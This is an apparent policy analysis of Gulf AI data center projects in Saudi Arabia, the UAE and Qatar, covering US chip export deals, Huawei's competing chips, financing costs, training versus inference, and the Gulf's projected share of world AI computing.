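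Marks argues that a computing tenant is more tied to its supplier than an oil customer, who can buy the next cargo from somebody else. This seems right for some tenants and wrong for others. Model weights are easy to move, because a trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about half an hour. Chips, customer data that local law keeps in the country, and services that need fast responses to nearby users are much harder to move. Marks says frontier training creates the longest lock-in. Most Saudi contracts are for inference, so by that account the kingdom has less hold over most of its current tenants than it would have over companies training frontier models.

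In Marks's analysis, whether the landlord business lasts depends on four conditions. Two of them are that electricity stays cheap when the state must build new plants to supply it, and that Humain finds enough customers. Regional businesses are reliable customers but may not use all of Humain's planned 6 GW.

Chinese AI companies would be the natural tenants for the empty space, because they are short of computing power. Humain has promised not to build on Chinese technology, but it could keep that promise and still rent American chips to a Chinese customer. Washington could later demand that Humain cut off such customers as a condition of getting more chips.

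Finally, the plans depend on whether the sites are for training or inference, and whether the law can support either. Nobody has settled whose law governs weights produced in a Saudi data center, or whether the Saudi government could block an American order to disclose them. The kingdom's data protection law covers personal data and was not written for frontier models.

If all this goes well, Marks thinks the result could resemble either Singapore or Ireland. Singapore spent 30 years turning its place in the semiconductor business into universities, skilled workers and design firms of its own. Ireland has hosted American data centers for decades but still mostly just provides a place to put them. Saudi spending so far leans toward the Irish outcome.

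### Rivalry between Abu Dhabi and Riyadh

Abu Dhabi set up MGX in 2024, Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025, and Qatar followed with its own company, Qai, that December. Abu Dhabi unveiled its 5 GW campus and Saudi Arabia announced a 6.6 GW target during the same Trump visit. The governments appear to be competing, although Peng Xiao of G42 told the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, "I don’t see this as competition at all". Shared advice may explain some of the resemblance. Phenomenal World observes that a handful of consultancies advise all these governments and have given them similar national plans.

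The Gulf governments are building data centers separately, and what they build is better evidence of their intentions than what their executives say. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, argues in *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* that building separately weakens their bargaining position with American suppliers. Soliman (2025) proposes in *From Crude to Compute* that the states each build capacity quickly, then connect it into one network. Alexander saw no sign of such a project in April 2026.

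The lack of coordination also undercuts the Saudi hope, which Marks describes, of steadying computing prices as OPEC, the oil exporters' group, does for crude. OPEC raises prices when its members hold back supply together. Unlike oil left in the ground, which keeps its value, an idle chip is out of date within a few years, so holding back computing would be expensive even for states that trusted each other.

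### Three ways of choosing suppliers

The UAE aims to own a share of every part of the AI industry. State-linked companies run data centers and cloud services and develop models, and MGX holds stakes in American AI companies. To get American chips, the UAE had to distance itself from China. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the conditions included ending G42's partnerships with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. G42 told CSIS that it had scrapped $1.7–2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, though one of its representatives admitted that much of the equipment had already lost value.

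G42's break with China is real inside its own facilities but much less clear outside them, so IISS overstates it by calling it clean. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that G42's holdings in Chinese companies had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. In February 2024, the state telecoms company e& also signed a new agreement with Huawei that covers data centers.

Saudi Arabia negotiates separate deals with Nvidia, Qualcomm, Google Cloud and others, and it has kept Huawei in its 5G mobile network. The US government has objected to Huawei's role since 2019 but has not imposed a condition like Microsoft's. Phenomenal World reports that the state oil company Aramco runs DeepSeek's models in its own data centers and that a Saudi state company has a $2 billion venture with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo.

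Qatar has emphasized language more. Its Fanar project builds Arabic models, on the view that systems trained on American or Chinese text bring foreign assumptions into schools and public services. Qatar is also entering the data center business through a $20 billion venture between Qai and the investment firm Brookfield.

### Money spread across suppliers

State-owned investors worldwide put $66 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to IISS. About 35% of that came from three Gulf funds: Mubadala ($12.9 billion), the Kuwait Investment Authority ($6 billion) and the Qatar Investment Authority ($4 billion). IISS also reports that the seven largest Gulf funds supplied a record 43% of sovereign investment across all sectors that year, including commitments and announced partnerships. Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* puts their total at $126 billion.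 The largest spender, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, committed $36.2 billion, mostly to buy the video game company Electronic Arts, according to the trade publication Communicate.

Most of the technology money goes to the United States, but some goes to Europe and China. The UAE has committed between $35 billion and $59 billion to data centers in France, where MGX is a partner in a planned 1.4 GW campus. IISS lists MGX as an investor in Mistral, the leading French AI company, but Alexander names a Saudi fund's subsidiary as an investor and says only that MGX was reportedly considering investing. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority invested in the Chinese developer MiniMax in January 2026. After the war with Iran began, the authority and the Saudi fund put more than twice as much into emerging markets, including China, as into developed ones, according to The National's *No slowdown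 in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war* (2026).

K2 Think is a cheaper hedge than any of these. MBZUAI built it with G42 and the American chip company Cerebras, and IISS found no evident contractual barrier to using a Chinese base model. G42's promises to Microsoft concerned hardware and corporate ties, and anyone can download Qwen, the Chinese model on which K2 Think is based. A ministry that builds its services around one family of models must still pay to adapt and retrain if it switches.

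Hedging matters to these governments because hosting a data center doesn't make them independent. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand records from American companies wherever the servers are. IISS points out that those records include the questions people put to an AI system. These questions can reveal an oil company's production forecasts or the crises a ministry is preparing for.

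### What inference can satisfy

Most of these motives don't require anyone to train a frontier model in the Gulf. A data center earns about the same rent per gigawatt whatever its chips are used for. Training helps the owner mainly because one laboratory can rent a whole gigawatt, which hundreds of regional businesses together might not. The export plan is to sell inference. Gulf governments have so far competed and sought prestige through announced gigawatts of capacity and models like K2 Think.

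To build domestic AI capability, Gulf states need to train some models of their own on chips that their own companies control. The chips that Washington has allowed G42 and Humain to buy may contribute more to that capability than a gigawatt of data center capacity leased to OpenAI. Local engineers would learn something from running a frontier cluster, but the American tenant would still own the finished model.

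Hosting frontier training would strengthen the security motive most. Washington could replace a lost inference site with capacity elsewhere, for a price, but it would find it harder to give up a site that was in the middle of a major training run and held the weights of an unreleased model. That difficulty is also a good reason for Washington to keep such runs in the United States.

Sheikh Tahnoon's reported belief that AI will soon be able to do any job could be a reason either to buy inference or to train models domestically. If he is right, a government could get most of the benefit by buying inference, for as long as American companies were willing and allowed to sell it. A ruler who feared that they might one day refuse, or be forbidden, to sell it would have a reason to want enough chips at home to train a frontier model without them.

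## The argument that Gulf capital and data centers strengthen American AI

Supporters of the Gulf projects argue that, even apart from energy, the projects would strengthen American AI. They say that Gulf investors accept lower returns than American ones, so the AI industry can buy more chips, including for sites in the United States. They also expect a region that builds on American chips, cloud services and models to keep buying them, and to sell services based on them across Africa and Asia. Finally, they expect China's Huawei to find few customers left in the region if American companies get there first.

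Analysts at SemiAnalysis made most of this case within days of the May 2025 announcements. In *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) expected the deals to ease American shortages of power and capital. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that turning Gulf governments away would push them toward China. Soliman (2025) agrees in *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh*, and objects to judging willing partners mainly by whether they are democracies.

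Chavez (2025) is more guarded in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Chavez thinks the deals could let the United States build security rules and standards of responsible use into other countries' AI infrastructure, but warns that without enforcement and continued American leverage, they could spread technology that is American in name but harmful to American interests.

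### What cheaper capital buys

An AI data center costs billions of dollars before it earns anything, and its chips are out of date within a few years. The return investors demand is therefore a large part of what a tenant pays. The biggest American cloud companies have cash, but according to Patel and colleagues, their finance chiefs hold back from speculative projects. More than 150 smaller companies that rent out AI chips will take the risk, but their credit is so weak that one rise in interest rates can end a project. Gulf funds could supply the capital in both cases.

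Accepting a lower return on the investment could save the tenant about $1 billion a year, by a rough calculation. Suppose an investor puts up the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi and recovers it, with a return, in five equal yearly payments. The standard loan formula sets each payment at cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−5), where r is the yearly return. The tenant would pay $10.5 billion a year at 12% and $9.5 billion at 8%. Both rates are only illustrations, but the difference is almost three times what the Saudi electricity tariff saves. At the lower rate, the same yearly payment would cover 11% more computing.

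Cheap financing is a better reason to deal with the Gulf than cheap power, if the tenant gets the benefit. The tenant may not, because when computing is scarce, an owner with low financing costs can charge the market price and keep the difference.

Capital is also easier to move across borders than electricity. A Gulf fund that accepts an 8% return could finance a campus in Texas on the same terms, and Gulf funds held American assets long before anyone offered them AI chips. The capital argument therefore supports building in the Gulf only if the funds would otherwise invest less in America. Matching investment is meant to tie Gulf construction to investment in America. In May 2025, the White House announced that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

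### How much of the money has arrived

Patel and colleagues thought total Gulf commitments could approach a trillion dollars, but the headline figures are a poor guide to how much American AI will receive. They describe just over $80 billion of the $600 billion Saudi package as cross-border technology spending. DataVolt, a Saudi data center developer, is to put $20 billion of that into American sites. Most of the rest is spending by Oracle, Google and others on projects in Saudi Arabia.

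Qatar's figure is harder still to interpret. On November 23, 2026, Washington agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for the country through 2028. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) links this to an economic partnership from May 2025 worth at least $1.2 trillion. That total is more than five times Qatar's annual GDP and includes more than direct investment in the United States. The department gave no figure for money invested in the eighteen months since the pledge.

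Actual spending is much smaller. The three Gulf funds that IISS names put about $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure worldwide in 2025. If all of it had gone into American data centers, it would have paid for between 0.6 and 1 GW, depending on which Epoch AI cost estimate is used. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 21 GW in 2026. Loans on top of the funds' own money could double or triple the capacity they pay for, and other Gulf investors are spending too, but the American buildout does not depend on this money.

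Some matching capacity exists. By May 2025, Core42, the cloud unit of G42, was running a 10 MW data center in Fort Worth, Texas, and had a 70 MW campus in upstate New York that Patel and colleagues thought could pass 200 MW in 2026. At 200 MW, the New York site would match the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus and equal 4% of the full campus.

Supporters can reply that pledges of this size always take years to pay out, and that Washington can release chips as the money arrives. Tying chips to investment in this way became harder in July 2026, when the UAE gained license-free access. But the approval of G42 and Core42 lapses in April 2027, so the administration will soon have a chance to ask what the UAE has built in America.

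### Whether the Gulf takes chips from American buyers

The capital argument depends on money being what limits the industry. If the limit is how many chips factories can make, more money mostly raises prices or changes who gets chips first. Khaldoon Al Mubarak of Mubadala suggests such a supply limit when he ranks compute ahead of capital as a bottleneck. Epoch AI's report that Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip because memory is expensive and scarce also points to one.

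In a market like that, a chip sold to the Gulf in 2026 is usually one that another buyer didn't get. How much this hurts American companies depends on who uses the chip. Under the preliminary agreement of 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, with four fifths going to American companies operating there. The Qatari deal reserves two thirds of the chips for data centers that American companies run. The table compares these ceilings with the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026, and spreads Qatar's total over two years.

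| Buyer | Chips a year, at most | Share of Nvidia's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| American companies in the UAE | 400,000 | 6.8% |
| G42 | 100,000 | 1.7% |
| American companies in Qatar | 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Qai | 50,000 | 0.8% |

The Emirati and Qatari companies would together take about 2.5% of Nvidia's output. Saudi Arabia's Humain would add to that. Its first order was for 18,000 chips, and it has talked of hundreds of thousands over five years. Deliveries so far are probably far below all these ceilings, since the largest Gulf cluster had not opened by early December.

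Patel and colleagues go further and argue that Western buyers gain overall. This is plausible for the chips that American companies install in the Gulf. Microsoft can use a chip in Abu Dhabi for much of what it would do with one in Virginia, and can start using it sooner if the Virginia site is still waiting for a grid connection. Large Gulf orders should also encourage chip and memory makers to build more factories, though the extra supply would take years to arrive. The chips that G42, Humain and Qai own do leave fewer for other buyers in the short run, but the loss is small, so displacement is a weak objection to the deals at their present size.

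### The export program and Pax Silica

In July 2025 the Trump administration made it formal policy to promote the adoption of American AI abroad. Executive Order 14320 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program for exporting "full-stack" packages, and the department launched it on October 21, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. In each package, a group of companies offers hardware, data services, models, security and applications together, so a foreign ministry or bank can buy a working system from one seller.

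The program moved slowly after that. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) describes how the department invited proposals in April 2026 and excluded Chinese companies and technology. By July it had 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That was three times as many as officials expected, and IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that they worried about having too few staff.

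On November 16, 2026, the department chose the first 33 groups. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, explains what they gain. American commercial diplomats will offer their packages to foreign governments from a menu, and the companies get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, open for applications since November 30, supports single deals that don't include every layer. (The "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.)

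After sixteen months, the program has a catalog, but nobody can yet tell whether it has led any buyer to choose an American system. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, feared that the program would mainly endorse deals that companies were going to close anyway. They also argue that it faces an awkward choice, because the deals that need government help are the most likely to lack a sound business case, and the countries where China is a serious rival are the ones that most want to buy from both sides. The single-deal phase may help, because its applicants must show evidence of an actual buyer.

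The big Gulf projects did not come out of this program. Most of them predate the order, and the Commerce Department announced the Qatari chip deal as an agreement between governments. They are more closely connected to Pax Silica, a State Department initiative that brings partner countries into agreements on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centers. The Trump administration launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and Qatar and the UAE joined the following month. Some accounts wrongly credit it to the Biden administration, but the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* also dates it to 2025, alongside the export program.

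Washington has since enlarged Pax Silica. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports new initiatives in June, and in August the State Department started a program to speed trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Joining Pax Silica formally commits a Gulf government to the American side of the supply chain, but whether its ministries and companies keep buying American technology depends more on what they have already installed.

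### What keeps customers, and whether it takes training

Winter-Levy and Tawil want the government to back "sticky" uses, where a customer who has connected a system to its records and daily work would find it expensive to switch. A hospital group that runs its appointments and billing through one company's AI agents is such a customer, unlike a developer who sends questions to whichever model is cheapest that week.

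By this standard the Gulf deals vary a lot. As part of Microsoft's investment, G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and to move key parts of its infrastructure there. A binding agreement backs the partnership's security and export-control promises. It provides for arbitration in London and a joint compliance committee that is meant to meet quarterly. Amazon is to operate the cloud in its Saudi AI Zone. Humain, by contrast, plans to own and run its Nvidia-based data centers itself and to train national models in them. Chavez treats all of these as American partnerships, but in Humain's data centers the United States sells little more than chips and the software that drives them. Humain could run a Chinese model on this hardware, as Aramco has done in its own data centers.

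Some evidence supports the next step in the argument, that Gulf companies carry American technology abroad. Core42 already ran American chips in African data centers in 2025, and it planned sites in France and Italy. This is a modest start, given that Soliman expects the Gulf to serve much of Asia and Africa. Gulf companies may also carry Chinese technology, because their governments are hedging.

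All of this requires only inference. A bank in Nairobi becomes attached to a service it uses every day, and has no reason to care where the developer trained the model. The export program's packages consist of cloud services, models and applications, which a buyer can use without a gigawatt training cluster nearby.

Supporters have two decent replies. First, a single laboratory that rents hundreds of megawatts for training can pay for power lines and buildings that inference customers later share. Second, training ties an AI developer to its chip supplier more tightly than inference does. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

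The first reply is about financing, which a large inference customer could support equally well. The second is true of whoever writes the training software. In Abu Dhabi that would be OpenAI or another American laboratory, which Washington does not need to win over. The second reply applies better to MBZUAI and Humain, which train their own models, but they need far fewer chips than a frontier cluster uses.

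### How many chips Huawei can export

MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to Export Ascend 910B AI Chips to Middle East* reports that in mid-2025 Huawei was offering only a few thousand older chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia. The company approached MBZUAI, among others, but interest was limited and it had closed no deals. Trump officials who favored the Gulf projects saw the offers as another reason to move quickly, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

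Estimates of Huawei's total output in 2025 varied widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips, most or all of them for China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used 800,000 as a very aggressive estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many, so the officials who worried about Huawei were right that it could grow quickly. But the Council calculated that even at that level, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia.

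Patel and colleagues agreed in May 2025 that Huawei lacked the capacity to export, and concluded that the deals would win the region before China could compete. But if Huawei couldn't fill orders, the deals were less urgent, because a delay of a year or two while Washington negotiated better terms would have done little harm.

Huawei has more to offer foreign customers at the end of 2026. With Beijing's support, it is leading a campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad and has explored Malaysia and Egypt as markets, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Chen (2026) reported plans for a fourth-quarter launch in South Korea in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*, and Patrick (2026) reported that Huawei was considering Latin America in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin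 America, cloud chief says*. Since November 30, foreign customers have been able to rent computing on its Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Renting lets Huawei win foreign users without shipping them chips, as long as they accept servers in China or wherever else Huawei has them.

Huawei's chips are still in very short supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 23 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects that the full 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi will hold about 2 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's entire 2026 output would fill less than half of it. If Huawei exported 5% of that output, all foreign buyers together would get about 44,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a sixth of the 253,000 expected in the cluster's first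 200 MW. Chinese customers also want these chips. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 production of that model, and Huawei recently raised the model's price by 60%.

Huawei is therefore not a realistic supplier for a frontier training cluster in the Gulf, but it is a more serious rival in inference. Much inference work depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, and by Epoch AI's rough price estimates, Huawei's 950DT offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. A few thousand 950DTs could run a ministry's services, and Beijing could supply them for political reasons even while Chinese companies wait for chips.

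American chip sales shut China out only if Chinese companies don't end up using the chips. Sacks thought theft would be easy to prevent because an inspector could visit a data center and count the racks. Patel and colleagues also favor physical inspection, since an owner can fake the location that a chip reports. But counting racks does not reveal who is renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, is meant to deal with this by restricting chip exports to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia and Brazil, except for companies with American headquarters. Washington may have good reasons, but the license requirement makes American chips harder for local companies to buy in places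 where Huawei is looking for customers.

Supporters' best argument about Huawei is that it could have enough chips to compete in the Gulf by the end of the decade. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Exporting a tenth of that output would fill more than half of a 1 GW cluster like Stargate UAE. Huawei would find it harder to win customers who had spent four years building on American systems, and that is a fair reason to sell to the Gulf now. But most of those customers will be buying inference, and Washington could supply all the inference chips the region can use while keeping the largest training runs in the United States.

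## How much of the world's AI computing the Gulf would hold, and for what use

At its full 5 GW, the Abu Dhabi campus would be far larger than any AI data center now operating, but its share of the world's AI computing would still be modest, probably 2–5% in 2030, because others are building too. The first 200 MW will hold about 0.5% when it opens. Some worries about the Gulf depend on that share, while others depend on whether a single site is big enough for a particular job, which can require only a tiny fraction of the world's AI computing.

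### Two kinds of gigawatt

Stargate UAE's 1 GW is about 3.3% of the roughly 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 1 GW is IT power, which runs the servers and the network between them, while the 30 GW also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

Epoch AI uses Nvidia's GB200 system to break down the difference between the power AI chips draw and the power the whole facility draws. A server draws 1.53 times as much power as the AI chips inside it, network switches and other equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and losses multiply it by another 1.4. The last factor converts IT power to facility power, so Stargate UAE's 1 GW of IT power becomes 1.4 GW for the whole facility, or 4.7% of the 2025 total.

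The world total has grown much larger since then. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's directory have 20.4 GW of facility power, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that they held 46% of the world's AI computing on December 3, 2026, which implies a world total of 44 GW. The share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%, so the total could be anywhere from 26 to 68 GW. The 44 GW estimate is probably somewhat too low, because the directory favors new sites, whose chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI also finds that data center power needs have been roughly doubling every year, which would turn 30 GW into 60. A reasonable compromise between the two estimates is 50 GW.

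Forecasts for 2030 differ more. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects about 370 GW by 2031, with growth slowing to 25% in the last year, which implies about 300 GW in 2030. RAND projected up to 327 GW, as cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The IEA's forecast is much lower. It expects 120 GW of new capacity by the end of the decade, which would raise the 2025 total of 30 GW to only 150 GW, even if all the new capacity is for AI.

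| Gulf capacity (IT power) | End of 2025 (30 GW) | December 2026 (50 GW) | 2030, IEA pace (150 GW) | 2030, Europe 2031 pace (300 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 GW | 4.7% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 GW | 23% | 14% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

The bottom row assumes that the campus's 5 GW is all IT power, as Epoch AI does for the campus's first gigawatt. If the 5 GW includes cooling, the shares in that row fall by almost a third. The high figures for 2025 and 2026 are poor estimates of the campus's importance because they compare a campus that might exist in the 2030s with a world total from before it is built.

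Counting chips gives a similar share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 and expects the stock to triple in 2026. The first phase's 253,000 would be 0.5% of the resulting 48 million. The full gigawatt, which Epoch AI expects to open in January 2028, would have 2 million, or 1.4–2.1% of the world total if that total doubles or triples in 2027.

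### The Middle East Institute's 5 to 10%

*From Crude to Compute*, Soliman's paper for the Middle East Institute, gives a higher estimate, with the six Gulf monarchies taking a possible 5–10% of new AI chip deployments over the next decade. Building the whole Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's 1.9 GW by 2030 would add about 9.7 GW of facility power. That is nearly 10% of what the world would add between now and 2030 at the IEA's pace, but only 4% at the faster pace. In May 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast just over 6 GW for the whole Middle East by 2030, or 2–3% of the world's additions at the faster pace.

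Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that Europe, the Middle East and Africa together accounted for 21% of the power in proposals for data centers above 100 MW in the first half of 2026, up from 14% in 2025. To reach Soliman's range, the Gulf would need between a quarter and half of that share, in competition with gigawatt projects in France and elsewhere. His lower figure is possible if world growth slows and the Gulf builds on time. His upper figure would require considerably more capacity than the Gulf states have under construction.

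A few percent of the world's AI computing could still matter in a contest between the United States and China, because the Abu Dhabi campus would add a lot to China's total if China ever gained control of it. Europe 2031 puts China's current share at about 11% measured in gigawatts but only 5% measured in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. It projects that China's share of power will reach 15% by 2031. Around then, the Abu Dhabi campus would draw roughly a seventh as much power as all of China's AI data centers. If the efficiency gap lasted, the campus's American chips would do about a third as much computing as those data centers.

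### Reconciling the chip quotas

Patel and colleagues put the UAE's quota at 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. Epoch AI gives 100,000 a year for "G42 and/or Oracle". The two sources agree if Epoch AI's number covers only G42's share. Epoch AI probably lists Oracle because it is a partner in Stargate UAE, but as an American company, Oracle would draw on the other 400,000.

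A year of G42's 20% share happens to be just enough for the 200 MW first phase of Stargate UAE, which would run about 100,000 GB300 chips by TrendForce's power estimate. Epoch AI thinks that G42 will probably own the chips in Stargate UAE and that OpenAI will use them. Patel and colleagues likewise expected American cloud companies to rent some of G42's chips. G42's share of purchases is therefore a poor guide to who will use the chips.

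A full year's quota of GB300 servers would draw about 1 GW, so filling the 5 GW campus would take five years, or less with later chips that each draw more power. The quota equals 8.5% of Nvidia's output in 2026. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI, so a fully used quota would be roughly 5% of new AI computing worldwide. That is within Soliman's range, which suggests his estimate is closer to what Washington has been willing to allow than to what the Gulf is building.

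The licenses Washington has actually granted are smaller. In November 2025 it authorized 35,000 GB300s for G42 and Humain, equal to about 86,000 H100s, or 7% of one year's UAE quota. AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* reports that G42 must run its chips under a compliance system approved by the Commerce Department.

The number of licenses has mattered less in the UAE since the July 2026 rule exempted its government, G42, Core42 and several American companies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the American companies include Amazon, Apple and xAI. The rule's explanation in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), gives no yearly number of chips but refers to the May 2025 framework. The two governments may therefore still be applying the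 quota, but the Commerce Department can no longer enforce it on these buyers by refusing a license.

The same notice requires G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their approval. If they became U.S. companies, the split between Emirati and American buyers would formally disappear, though Sheikh Tahnoon might still control G42.

### What training needs and inference doesn't

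In the main phase of training, the chips inside one site must combine their results every few seconds, as would separate sites sharing a training run. A training cluster therefore needs a very fast network connecting tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and one bad link can delay the other chips.

Inference splits into independent jobs. A copy of a large model fits on one server or a few, and a copy answering a question from Nairobi doesn't need to exchange data with one answering a question from Mumbai. The operator can therefore spend less on the network and put the servers in many buildings.

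No user waits for a response during training, so a developer can train a model wherever there is power. Inference is better near its users, but how near depends on the task. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. The Commerce Department gave the Abu Dhabi campus's range as 2,000 miles, a distance at which a round trip takes at least 32 milliseconds. Between Virginia and Abu Dhabi, the minimum is about 110 milliseconds. A person talking to a voice assistant might notice the difference. An agent that works on a coding task for an hour could run in either place, so the Gulf's location becomes less valuable as agents account for more inference.

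Developers want the newest chips for training because slower chips would delay the model. Inference can run on older chips and with less precise arithmetic. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, while inference is more likely to use simpler formats such as 4-bit integers. Owners can therefore earn money from inference for years on chips that are no longer good enough for frontier training. That suits a company like Humain, which rents out computing and has thousands of potential customers for inference but only a handful for frontier training.

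### Training that runs on an inference site

The distinction between training and inference was clearer a few years ago, when training meant mostly learning to predict text. Laboratories now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, such as fixing a software bug, many times. A program or another model scores the attempts. The developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely, then repeats the process with the updated model. Making the attempts is inference, and on long tasks it can use most of the computing.

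In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at problems don't have to run where the developer adjusts its weights. The site running the attempts needs an updated copy of the weights from time to time and sends back mostly text. A 400-gigabit-per-second link would carry a trillion weights in 40 seconds. A laboratory could therefore adjust the weights in Texas and run the attempts in Abu Dhabi. A policy of allowing only inference in the Gulf would then fail at one of its main purposes, which is to keep the weights of unreleased models out of the region.

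Much of the rest of model development also fits on modest sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users and about half for research and development. In 2024, more of the research share went to experiments than to final training runs, and an experiment may need only a small part of a cluster.

Splitting up the campus would not rule out training either, though it would make one huge run less convenient. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the UAE as replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Data would take half a millisecond to travel by fiber between Emirati sites 100 km apart, which would be much closer together than many of the sites in Epoch AI's design for a split training run.

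An operator can also change what a cluster does. A site with a network built for training can switch to inference by loading a finished model. Switching from inference to training is harder if the owner chose a cheaper network, though even then the site could generate the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's satellite images can show how much cooling a building has, which is a decent guide to its power, but not whether the chips inside are being used for training or inference.

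### Where the laboratories train

No lab has reported training a frontier model in the Gulf. The largest cluster there had not opened by early December, and known uses of American chips in the region are mostly inference, such as OpenAI's pilot for the UAE government. Emirati institutions have trained Falcon and K2 Think, but neither is a frontier model.

Marks concludes from the American laboratories' compute contracts that the Gulf can get only marginal training runs before 2028. But the contracts alone don't prove that the training will happen elsewhere, because they are with suppliers, which could in principle provide some of the capacity from the Gulf, where Microsoft, Google and Amazon all do business.

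The construction plans are better evidence. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States will pass 9 GW by 2029. Anthropic expanded its contracts with Amazon and Google by several gigawatts in April 2026. When it needed more, it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the nearby Colossus 2. The first phase in Abu Dhabi will be a little smaller than Colossus 1, and Anthropic needed computing so badly that it might well have rented that phase if it had been running.

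Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, will no longer be exceptionally large by the time it is ready. Colossus 2, which has overtaken the New Carlisle site as the largest in Epoch AI's directory, already has 1.475 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months. If that continues, the largest site in January 2028 will have over 5 million H100-equivalents, and Stargate UAE will have about 40% as many.

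### How much would be enough to worry about

The Gulf's share of the world's AI computing is most useful for judging the concern about dependence. If the full campus went offline in 2030, the world would lose 2–5% of its AI computing. If computing grew as Europe 2031 describes, the industry would replace that loss in about five weeks of normal growth. American companies would still have plenty of computing. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

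A single tenant could be hit much harder. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, so 1 GW in Abu Dhabi would be around a tenth of its total. A company that lost a tenth of its computing could ration its services and delay some research, but one that lost a third would probably have to drop products or fall behind on its next model. Replacement capacity is also hard to find at short notice. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026 because computing was scarce. As a rough threshold, dependence becomes serious when one laboratory has more than a fifth of its computing in the Gulf, or does its most important training run there, even if the Gulf's share of the world total is tiny.

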